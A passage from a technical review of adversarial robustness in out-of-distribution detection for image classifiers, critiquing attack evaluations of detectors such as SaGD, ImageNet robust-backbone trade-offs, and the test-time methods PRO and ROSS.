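| Hypersphere | Yes | No | 0.868 | 0.717 | 0.790 |
| Hypersphere | No | Yes | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Hypersphere | Yes | Yes | 0.922 | 0.911 | 0.914 |
| Both geometries | No | No | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| Both geometries | Yes | No | 0.960 | 0.787 | 0.804 |
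| Both geometries | No | Yes | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Both geometries | Yes | Yes | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Adversarial training has the largest effect, raising the AUROC under PGD from 0.720 to 0.947 when the method uses both geometries without flat-minimum optimisation. The hyperbolic branch adds 0.04 to 0.08 to the AUROC under PGD when the network is trained adversarially, but its effect is inconsistent otherwise. Flat-minimum optimisation doesn't improve the full method's AUROC under PGD, but it lowers the average FPR95 from 32% to 28%.

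If these attacks tested the score's robustness, the table would be strong evidence for adversarial training on in-distribution data alone. It would also imply that adversarial training lowers clean AUROC by about 0.01, far less than in the experiments on AT and HAT.

### Which loss the SaGD attacks maximised

Li and colleagues write that they attacked both in-distribution images and outliers. They list PGD, FGSM (a single-step attack), FAB, Jitter and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all from the TorchAttacks toolbox, with ten steps for the iterative ones. These are attacks on classifiers. The toolbox's PGD and FGSM maximise cross-entropy, FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Jitter's loss, as given in the paper, measures the error of the class probabilities. In describing the attacks, Li and colleagues include no loss based on the nearest-neighbour distance and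 do not specify which labels the attacks used for outliers.

A further test, labelled "adaptive attacks", uses APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, and AutoAttack, a collection of classifier attacks that includes APGD. The label is misleading because, in their standard form, neither adapts to the detector. SaGD's AUROC was 0.945 under 1,000 steps of APGD and 0.930 under AutoAttack.

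The results themselves also suggest that the attacks missed the score:

- On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was 0.873 on clean images and 0.881 under PGD. An attack on the score should not improve detection, since the attacker could simply leave the image alone.
- When Li and colleagues trained SaGD with PGD instead of Jitter, its AUROC was 0.603 on clean images and 0.952 under FGSM.
- FGSM, with its single step, did more damage to SaGD than ten-step PGD on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
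- An undefended network with a Mahalanobis score still had an AUROC of 0.736 under PGD. By contrast, a direct double attack on the same score, at the same budget, left the undefended transformer with 0.000.

ATD allows another comparison, since both groups tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 on clean data and 0.839 under attack, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 0.943 and 0.688. The outlier datasets differ, which could explain part of the gap under attack, but the more obvious explanation is that Li and colleagues' attack was weaker.

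If nobody attacked the nearest-neighbour distance, the 0.947 measures how well SaGD detects outliers when an attacker is trying to change the classifier's labels. Its robustness as a detector is then unknown, though none of this proves that it is fragile.

The distance could stay the same under a classifier attack if the attack moves an embedding from one cluster into another. Suppose a cat's embedding lies 10 degrees from its $k$-th nearest neighbour on the unit sphere, a distance of 0.17. An attack that moves it into the middle of the dog cluster might leave it 10 degrees from its new $k$-th nearest neighbour, and the score would not change. An attack that turned it 30 degrees directly away from its original neighbour, towards an empty part of the sphere, could raise the distance to 0.68.

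This second attack is easy to implement. Within one step the attacker can treat the neighbour as fixed, and the gradient of the score is then

$$\nabla_x d = J(x)^\top\, \frac{z - z_{(k)}}{\|z - z_{(k)}\|_2},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the embedding, which describes how it changes with each pixel. The attack moves an in-distribution image along the sign of this gradient and an outlier against it, and looks up the neighbour again after every step.

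### Two meanings of "adversarially robust"

Some of the confusion comes from the term "adversarial robustness". Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* that researchers use it both for flagging images that fool the classifier and for resisting attacks on the detector.

Protecting a classifier from attacks and separating known from unknown classes can require opposite decisions about the same image. Suppose a small perturbation makes the classifier label a photograph of a cat as "dog". A detector that protects the classifier should reject the image. But if the detector's job is to separate known from unknown classes, it should accept the image, because it still shows a cat, and getting it rejected is the goal of an in-distribution attack. Li and colleagues explicitly want their detector to accept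 such images.

Lorenz and colleagues tested whether 16 post-hoc scores could tell clean test images from images perturbed to fool ordinary classifiers. They used no images of unknown classes, so the AUROCs don't measure how well the scores detect such images. The classifiers were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: DeepFool |
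|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.638 |
| GEN | 0.418 | 0.860 | 0.002 | 0.630 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.651 |

The MSP results fit the two-class example. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so it stops just past the boundary, where confidence is low and MSP can detect the attack. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget and ends far inside the wrong class. On ImageNet, the perturbed images almost always had higher confidence than clean ones.

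Mahalanobis distance caught nearly every PGD image on ImageNet, but the results on the undefended transformer show how easily a direct attack defeats it. (Lorenz and colleagues also print identical AUROCs for a 200-class version of ImageNet and for a transformer on the full dataset, for every score, so at least one of those columns must be a mistake.)

The ambiguity affects their account of earlier work. They write that detectors such as ALOE and OSAD usually treat images perturbed with FGSM or PGD as outliers, but both methods train the network to give perturbed in-distribution images their correct labels.

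Attacking only the classifier can also be misleading when the detector is meant to guard it. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines an energy score with measures of how close an image is to a decision boundary and how stable its prediction is under flips and crops. Gursoy and Mansard tested it on ordinary ImageNet classifiers with an attack budget of 4/255. They counted the images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, with the detector's threshold set to reject 5% of clean images.

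| Classifier | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T looked the safest of the four until the attack included the detector, and then it was the least safe.

### What an adequate attack includes

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of evaluation: strong attacks in place of FGSM, larger datasets than CIFAR-10, a strategy against known countermeasures, and attacks adapted to the detector. They encourage everyone to reach at least the first level. This order is unhelpful for judging whether a score resists attack, because a detector can pass the first two levels without anyone attacking its score.

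Tests of a detector have to attack the score it thresholds, and they have to include both the in-distribution attack and the outlier attack. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) found in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that some detectors resist one but fail against the other. Adding a double attack is useful, but it cannot replace the two single attacks.

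The gradient must pass through every step between the image and the score. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Gursoy and Mansard did something similar for the part of their score that would otherwise need second derivatives. If the detector uses random transformations, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws.

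*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used both ordinary PGD and an adapted attack to test a detector of manufacturing defects that shifts its input at random. On the MVTec-AD dataset, ordinary PGD at 8/255 lowered the AUROC from 0.977 to 0.762, and the adapted attack lowered it to 0.671. On VisA, another defect dataset, the adapted attack was slightly weaker, with an AUROC of 0.625 compared with 0.618 under ordinary PGD. Since a more sophisticated attack is not always stronger, it makes sense to run several and keep the most damaging result for each image.

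If a detector is meant to catch images that fool the classifier, the attack must both fool the classifier and evade the detector, and the evaluation must try different weightings of these two objectives. Gursoy and Mansard found that when they weighted evasion too heavily, the attack stopped fooling the classifier and its success rate fell to between 15% and 24%, so testing with a single badly chosen weight would have made their detector look robust.

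Some simple checks can expose a failed attack. AUROC under attack should not exceed clean AUROC, and more steps or a larger perturbation budget should not improve detection. Perturbations made against a different network should do less damage than those made against the detector itself. ATD passes this check. Its AUROC stayed between 0.865 and 0.928 under double attacks transferred from seven other detectors, but was 0.693 under a direct attack. Evaluators should also run the same attack on an undefended network, using the same detection score. If that network also keeps a high AUROC, the attack is probably too weak to support any conclusion about the defence.

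## The cost to clean detection on ImageNet

A robust backbone can make a detector worse even without an attack. On CIFAR, adversarial training usually lowered clean AUROC, but each experiment tried only one or two training budgets. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured clean detection on ImageNet for 15 networks with training budgets from zero to 8/255. They attacked no images, so their results don't measure how well a robust backbone protects a detector from attacks.

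### One architecture, fifteen networks

The 15 networks belong to a collection of 56 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. Their training methods include adversarial training, data augmentation, self-supervised pretraining and recent recipes for higher accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues computed 21 post-hoc scores from every network and tested them on eight outlier datasets. SSB-Hard and NINCO are semantically close to ImageNet, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are more distant. The others are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of synthetic images for testing weaknesses such as sensor failures.

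Many of the scores have adjustable settings, which Krumpl and colleagues tuned on validation images that included outliers. An operator without sample outliers might get somewhat worse results than they reported.

The adversarially trained networks come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which studied whether robust features are useful for other tasks. The paper used the same training schedule at every perturbation budget, including zero, so the network with ε = 0 is a much better control than the vision transformer in the 2022 CIFAR experiments.

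Krumpl and colleagues list the ℓ∞ budgets ε as plain numbers from 0.5 to 8.0, which are brightness levels out of 255. The file names in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a public release of the networks, use the same shorthand ("linf_eps4.0"). Salman and colleagues also report 63.9% accuracy for the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, the same as in the table below.

Each ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 3 changes each value by about 2/255 if spread evenly. A length of 0.5 changes each by about a third of a brightness level, where one level is 1/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 12, well beyond the largest ℓ2 budget in the series.

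The AUROC and FPR95 figures come from *One Model, Many Behaviors* and are averages over all 21 scores and all eight outlier datasets. Calibration error is the typical difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training budget | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 0) | 75.9% | 0.889 | 42.3% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2, 0.01 | 75.7% | 0.885 | 44.4% | 3.0% |
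| ℓ2, 0.03 | 75.9% | 0.884 | 45.0% | 2.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.05 | 75.6% | 0.889 | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 74.9% | 0.885 | 44.5% | 2.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 74.2% | 0.879 | 47.0% | 1.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.875 | 48.1% | 1.6% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.5% | 0.860 | 51.6% | 3.4% |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.9% | 0.799 | 65.7% | 9.1% |
| ℓ2, 5 | 56.2% | 0.745 | 71.3% | 12.7% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.873 | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 72.1% | 0.859 | 53.0% | 2.8% |
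| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 69.1% | 0.834 | 59.0% | 4.8% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.803 | 65.5% | 8.9% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.706 | 73.2% | 13.3% |

### Weak training is cheap and strong training is expensive

Up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, AUROC stays within 0.006 of the control and shows no trend. Each budget has only one network, so differences this small may be variation between training runs. At a budget of 0.5, AUROC is only 0.014 below the control, but FPR95 is about six percentage points higher.

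Clean detection then worsens quickly. An ℓ2 budget of 3 lowers AUROC by 0.09, and the detectors accept on average about two thirds of clean outliers. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowers AUROC by 0.18, and the detectors accept almost three quarters. This roughly matches the linear model, in which a small budget removes only the weakest features.

The standard deviation of AUROC across combinations of score and dataset is about 0.1 at every budget, so a good score on an easy dataset can do far better than these averages. The decline still occurs across different kinds of outliers. Krumpl and colleagues found that in all four groups of outlier datasets, detection improves with accuracy up to about the accuracy of an ordinary network.

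At the same accuracy, the ℓ∞ networks tend to have an AUROC about 0.01 lower than the ℓ2 networks. For example, the ℓ∞ network trained at 1/255 is more accurate than the ℓ2 network trained at 1 but detects outliers no better.

Adversarial training with a small budget makes classification much more robust. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), whose collection of networks Krumpl and colleagues adapted, attacked these networks' label predictions with 40 steps of PGD at 0.5/255. The network trained with ε = 0 classified 18.9% of the perturbed images correctly. An ℓ2 budget of 0.05 raised this to 46.9%, with no visible loss in clean detection, and a budget of 0.5 raised it to 64.3%. Raising the budget to 1 added almost nothing, and at 5 accuracy on the perturbed images fell to 53.6%, because the network's clean accuracy was only 56%.

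Training with a budget of about 0.5, or perturbations of a third of a brightness level, may protect a detection score against similarly tiny changes, but it seems unlikely to do much at the usual 8/255. This attack was only a sixteenth that large, and its step size was four times its budget, so it may have missed some damaging perturbations. It also targeted labels and not detection scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that a training budget of about 0.5 gives an operator most of the benefit with little loss of clean detection.

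### Which scores lose most

Krumpl and colleagues report that, among networks less accurate than the ordinary one, detection varies steeply with accuracy for MSP and GEN. It varies modestly for nearest-neighbour distance and for fDBD, a score based on how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. They base this on plots of each score against accuracy and do not give a number for every score at every budget. Only about half of these less accurate networks come from the adversarial training series. Most of the others used data augmentation or self-supervised pretraining, so the plots are only a rough guide to how adversarial training affects each score.

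One reason for the difference is that MSP tends to confuse outliers with in-distribution images that the network misclassifies. AUROC is an average over in-distribution images, so it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $a$ is the network's accuracy, $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC for correctly classified images against outliers, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for misclassified images. If adversarial training lowered only $a$, AUROC would still fall. Krumpl and colleagues report $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ for three scores, averaged over all 56 networks. The last column shows how much the drop in accuracy between ε = 0 and 8/255 would lower AUROC by itself.

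| Score | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Fall due to accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.049 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.011 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.000 |

GRAM compares correlations between features in several layers of the network with those in the training data. Its score depends very little on whether the label is right. MSP loses more than four times as much from wrong labels as the nearest-neighbour score does, which is consistent with the plots.

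### Lost accuracy explains only part of the cost

Extra misclassified images directly account for little of the average loss in AUROC. Over all scores, the AUROC is roughly 0.10 higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, so a drop in accuracy of 21 percentage points should lower the average by about 0.02. The actual fall at 8/255 is 0.18. The difference between the two groups may be larger in strongly robust networks than in the whole collection, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain the rest. Most of the loss must come from poorer separation of outliers from correctly classified images or from misclassified ones.

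Accuracy could still be a good indicator of whatever causes the loss. Within the adversarially trained series it is an excellent one, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the accuracies and average AUROCs in the table. (Krumpl and colleagues report only 0.38 for adversarial training, because they treat each score and outlier group as a separate point.)

Outside the series, the relation breaks down:

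| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 | 62.9% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 0.757 | 69.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 | 58.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 | 40.8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2, 3 | 62.9% | 0.799 | 65.7% |
| Stylized images only | 60.2% | 0.847 | 47.2% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2, 5 | 56.2% | 0.745 | 71.3% |

TorchVision 2 is the most accurate of the 56 networks, thanks to a modern training recipe with strong augmentation and regularisation. Its average AUROC is almost the same as that of the adversarially trained network with an ℓ2 budget of 5, whose accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. A network trained on images whose textures were replaced with those of paintings is less accurate than the adversarially trained network with a budget of 3, but detects outliers clearly better. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee good detection,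 and low accuracy alone does not reduce detection as much as strong adversarial training does.

Salman and colleagues give another reason to distrust accuracy as a measure of a network's features. They froze the features of ImageNet networks and trained a new linear classifier on them for a different task. On CIFAR-10, features from the best robust networks gave 95.5% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for features from ordinary networks. The best budget for this task was an ℓ2 norm of 3, which lowered AUROC by 0.09 in Krumpl and colleagues' tests.

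These results are compatible, because the new classifier learns from labelled examples of the new classes while a post-hoc score has no such examples. The features of a strongly robust network may contain useful information about unfamiliar images that the usual scores don't capture. But CIFAR-10 is unusually favourable. For most of the 12 tasks, the best budgets were about ten times smaller, and Salman and colleagues suspect that large budgets erase fine detail those tasks need.

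### Logit margins

Krumpl and colleagues remark that adversarial training compresses logit margins, the differences between the largest logit and the others. This is plausible, since training on worst-case images discourages confident outputs. But they measured logits and features only in an ordinary network and three networks trained for high accuracy, none of them adversarially trained.

The largest logits for in-distribution images and outliers are more alike in networks trained with MixUp (training on blends of two images), CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) or TorchVision 2, which uses both. With iNaturalist as the outliers, the FPR95 of the largest logit was 31% for the ordinary network, 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2.

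Compression alone would not cause this drop in AUROC. Suppose the largest logit averages 16 on in-distribution images and 10 on outliers, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The AUROC is then 0.98. Halving every logit gives averages of 8 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the AUROC at 0.98. If the averages were instead 8 and 6, with the same standard deviation of 1, the AUROC would fall to 0.92. Compression therefore has to shrink the gap between in-distribution images and outliers proportionally more than it shrinks the spread within each group. Testing this explanation would require measuring both groups' logits at each training budget.

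### Calibration

Poorer calibration could explain the worse detection at strong budgets, but not at weak ones. Between ε = 0 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, calibration error falls from 3.5% to 1.6%, yet detection gets slightly worse. The two deteriorate together only from a budget of about 1. Comparison with other networks also counts against the explanation. NoisyMix, an augmentation method, has almost the same calibration error as adversarial training at 8/255 (12.9% against 13.3%), but an AUROC of 0.864 instead of 0.706.

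Calibration also need not affect the AUROC of MSP, which depends only on how the images are ranked by confidence. If every confidence above 0.5 is lowered but all images stay in the same order, calibration may change a great deal while the AUROC stays the same.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict the table. It reports that robust ImageNet networks, including some from Salman and colleagues, have a lower calibration error than ordinary ones. But the two papers probably measure different things. Grabinski and colleagues define calibration error with an adjustable exponent, which can give more weight to the worst confidence levels. Their average for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks is 0.67, which is far too high to be a plain average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, because those networks are very confident and mostly right.

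Their finding that robust networks are less confident may nevertheless explain the dip in the table. An ordinary network is somewhat overconfident. Weak adversarial training would correct this, but strong training would make the network underconfident on clean images. Calibration error includes both overconfidence and underconfidence, so it would first fall and then rise as training gets stronger.

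Lowering a network's confidence doesn't help detection if confidence falls on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Grabinski and colleagues found that, on clean ImageNet images, the ordinary network's confidence distinguished its correct predictions from its incorrect ones better than the other networks' confidence did. They measured this with a precision–recall curve, which also depends on accuracy, so the ordinary network's higher accuracy may explain some of its advantage.

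### The score has to suit the backbone

Averaging over 21 scores makes the networks easier to compare, but in practice people deploy a single score. Krumpl and colleagues split the variation in AUROC across the whole collection by source. The kind of outlier accounted for 34%, the network by itself for 10% and the score by itself for 7%. The combination of network and score accounted for another 21%, more than the two individual effects together. Without the near outliers, which are hard for every detector, the combination's share rose to about a third.

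ReAct is an extreme case, with an FPR95 of 17% on the ordinary network and 89% on TorchVision 2. It clips unusually high feature values before computing the score, because outliers tend to produce irregular activations in ordinary networks. That pattern had largely disappeared in TorchVision 2. A ranking of scores on an ordinary backbone may therefore be a poor guide to which score works best on a robust one.

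For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance. This advice is sensible for clean images but could be wrong for attacked ones. On the robust CIFAR-10 backbones, relative Mahalanobis distance was the best score on clean images and the worst under a double attack.

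## Scores that perturb or smooth the input at test time

A detector can perturb each image at test time and use how stable its score is to judge whether the image is out-of-distribution. Two recent methods, PRO and ROSS, do this with any trained classifier. PRO searches for a perturbation that lowers the score, and ROSS adds random noise. Either could be used instead of adversarial training or combined with it.

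### PRO takes the lowest score nearby

Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO) comes from Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. (They are not the group that proposed ALOE.) It replaces a score $s(x)$ with the lowest value that the score takes near the image:

$$s^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta)$$

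The algorithm approximates this minimum. It computes the score and its gradient, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score. It does this $K$ times and returns the lowest of the $K+1$ scores computed, including the clean input's. It keeps the lowest because a step can overshoot, and Chen and colleagues found that large steps raised the scores of many outliers.

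Unlike PGD, the algorithm never clips the total change, so $\varepsilon$ limits only each step, and $K$ steps can change the image by up to $K\varepsilon$. The changes are still tiny. One setting for GEN on CIFAR-10 uses five steps of 0.001 on normalised pixel values. Normalisation usually divides CIFAR-10 pixels by about a quarter of their range, so the five steps together change a pixel by at most about a third of a brightness level.

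PRO can improve detection only if it lowers the scores of outliers more than those of in-distribution images. On a linear score it would subtract $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from every image and leave the ranking unchanged. Chen and colleagues plot how far MSP moves under a one-step perturbation, and it does move more on outliers. But MSP also moves more on any image with lower confidence. For example, if there are two classes and a perturbation lowers the logit margins of two images from 4.6 and 0.85 by 0.5 each, the first image's MSP falls from 0.990 to 0.984 and the second's from 0.70 to 0.59, but their order stays the same. Stability adds information only if the logits of outliers move more than those of equally confident in-distribution images.

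Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this on the related task of telling a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a small rotation or JPEG compression, and scored how stable the prediction was. On clean images this score did worse than MSP in every family of networks. Among images with similar margins, the size of the logit change predicted mistakes barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. Stability was much more useful for detecting attacked images. At 2/255 it separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP. An attacker who also penalised instability could evade detection, but far fewer of those attacks succeeded.

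### What a bounded training loss guarantees

Chen and colleagues expected PRO to work especially well on adversarially trained backbones. A small worst-case loss on an in-distribution image keeps its MSP high under attack, and they extend this limit from single images to the average. Suppose training keeps the average worst-case cross-entropy below some number $\mathcal E$:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta}\,-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] < \mathcal E$$

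They assume that the largest probability belongs to the true class $y$, so that $p_y$ equals MSP. Reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and the average of $\min_\delta \log p_{\max}$ is then above $-\mathcal E$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,p_{\max}(x+\delta)\Big] > e^{-\mathcal E}$$

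The assumption is false for every misclassified image, but the bound still holds because MSP is never smaller than the true class's probability.

The bound is fairly weak in practice. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about half of its test images under attack. For each of those images, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.69. The average loss over all test images is therefore at least 0.35, and the bound cannot guarantee an average confidence above 0.71. The guaranteed value would be lower than this, since the other half of the images also have some loss.

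More importantly, the bound covers only in-distribution images. PRO also needs the network's confidence to fall on outliers, and Chen and colleagues argue that it will because training never makes the network stable on them. PRO therefore benefits if robustness does *not* extend to outliers, whereas a detector needs that robustness to withstand attacks on outliers. On the AT and HAT backbones tested in 2022, attacks on in-distribution images and on outliers shifted MSP by about the same amount, which suggests that PRO might have little difference in stability to exploit. The comparison is only indirect, because an attack on an outlier raises its score and PRO lowers it.

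### A large gain on one network

Chen and colleagues tested PRO on clean images from six outlier datasets. Their default backbone was an ordinary ResNet-18, with results averaged over three training runs. They also used four networks that they describe as robust. For each of these, the table gives the average result with GEN alone and with PRO applied to GEN.

| CIFAR-10 backbone | FPR95, GEN | FPR95, PRO | AUROC, GEN | AUROC, PRO |
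|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ResNet-18 | 41.04% | 29.60% | 0.903 | 0.918 |
| LRR | 42.85% | 19.82% | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.42% | 23.91% | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.15% | 27.21% | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| AugMix ResNeXt | 24.23% | 23.92% | 0.932 | 0.934 |

PRO halves FPR95 on LRR and lowers it considerably on the default network. It changes FPR95 little on the other three robust networks, and raises it on two of them. Much of the improvement on LRR comes from SVHN, where FPR95 falls from 64% to 13%, although it also halves on CIFAR-100. GEN was an unusually poor starting point on LRR, where plain MSP has an FPR95 of 32.85%. LRR-CARD-Deck reaches 21.41% with plain MSP, nearly as good as the best PRO result.

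Applying PRO to MSP lowers FPR95 by about six percentage points on both the default network and LRR but barely changes AUROC. This fits the two-class example, in which lower confidence alone makes an image look unstable.

PRO's benefit mostly disappears when the in-distribution data has more classes. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, PRO changes GEN's average FPR95 by no more than one percentage point on any of five networks. On an ordinary ImageNet network, it changes GEN's FPR95 from 65.3% to 65.1% on near outliers and from 35.6% to 37.2% on more distant ones. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation shifts in-distribution scores more as the number of classes grows, so stability separates in-distribution inputs from outliers less well. They also chose $\varepsilon$ and $K$ using a benchmark's validation set, which includes outliers, and the best values differ between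 backbones.

### Robustness to corruptions and to attacks

The four robust networks do not test the argument about adversarial training. Chen and colleagues call LRR adversarially trained, but they took it from a list of networks that are robust to common corruptions. The list comes from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark with separate rankings for attacks and corruptions. The attack rankings measure accuracy under the worst perturbation that a set of attacks can find. The corruption ranking measures average accuracy on images with noise, blur, fog and similar damage that is not optimised against the network.

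Learning rate rewinding (LRR) prunes a network by alternating between training it and removing some of its weights, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) combines LRR with either Gaussian noise or AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image. A CARD-Deck is an ensemble of these pruned networks, half trained with AugMix and half with noise, and the binary version restricts every weight to two values. None of these methods searches for a worst-case perturbation. Diffenderfer and colleagues criticize the previous best method for needing adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute.

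Networks that are robust to corruptions are not necessarily robust to attacks. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), a network trained on many common corruptions resisted attacks no better than an ordinary one, and adversarially trained networks resisted corruptions no better either. Evidence on whether adversarial training helps against corruptions is mixed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fog or altered contrast, but Croce and colleagues found a clear improvement on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, particularly for networks trained in the $\ell_2$ norm. The choice of training budget may explain some of the disagreement, since *On the effectiveness of adversarial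 training against common corruptions* (2021) points out that earlier comparisons used public robust networks without adjusting that budget.

The LRR result therefore shows that PRO can work very well with one corruption-robust network. It is unclear whether adversarial training would help, and it might give PRO a worse score to start from. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found that MSP detects clean outliers less well on $\ell_\infty$-robust networks than on ordinary ones, though about equally well on $\ell_2$-robust ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tests 21 scores on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, but PRO and ROSS are not among them, so it doesn't settle the question.

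### ROSS takes the median over noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues introduced ROSS, which makes 25 copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and computes an ordinary detection score on every copy. The median of the 25 scores, $S_{\text{med}}$, is the smoothed score. The median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, is the typical distance of the 25 scores from their median and measures instability. ROSS combines them as

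$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0, S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

The cut-off $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If their deviations are 0.01 and 0.1, their final scores are 2.3 and 0.95. An image with a median of 0.4 is below the cut-off, so its final score stays 0.4 however small its deviation is. Stoica and colleagues added the cut-off because some distant outliers have stable but low scores.

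On clean images, combining instability with the median works little better than using the median alone. With GEN as the base score, adding instability raises the average AUROC from 0.837 to 0.847 on CIFAR-10 and changes it by less than 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Used alone, low instability identifies in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.705 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet. Outliers were usually more stable than in-distribution images on those last two datasets, the opposite of what both ROSS and PRO assume.

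The reported improvement in FPR95 on CIFAR-10, from 53.8% to 45.8%, is also puzzling, because the formula never moves an image's score across the cut-off $S_{95}$. If exactly 95% of test images score above $S_{95}$, ROSS and the plain median must accept the same outliers and have the same FPR95. The improvement is possible only if the cut-off from the validation images was too low for the test images, so a well-calibrated detector may not show it. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the two FPR95s are nearly equal, as expected from the formula.

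### Attacks in both directions

Stoica and colleagues attacked the detectors with 40 steps of PGD, perturbing either the in-distribution images or the outliers. The backbones were ordinary ResNet-18s from a standard detection benchmark. These are the average AUROCs with GEN and with fDBD, the score based on distance to the decision boundaries:

| Score | CIFAR-10, 4/255: in | Out | CIFAR-10, 8/255: in | Out | CIFAR-100, 4/255: in | Out |
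|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.524 | 0.241 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.233 |
| GEN with PRO | 0.719 | 0.413 | 0.560 | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.228 |
| GEN with ROSS | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.543 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| fDBD | 0.589 | 0.435 | 0.355 | 0.179 | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.724 | 0.476 | 0.541 | 0.196 | 0.388 | 0.284 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.571 | 0.585 |

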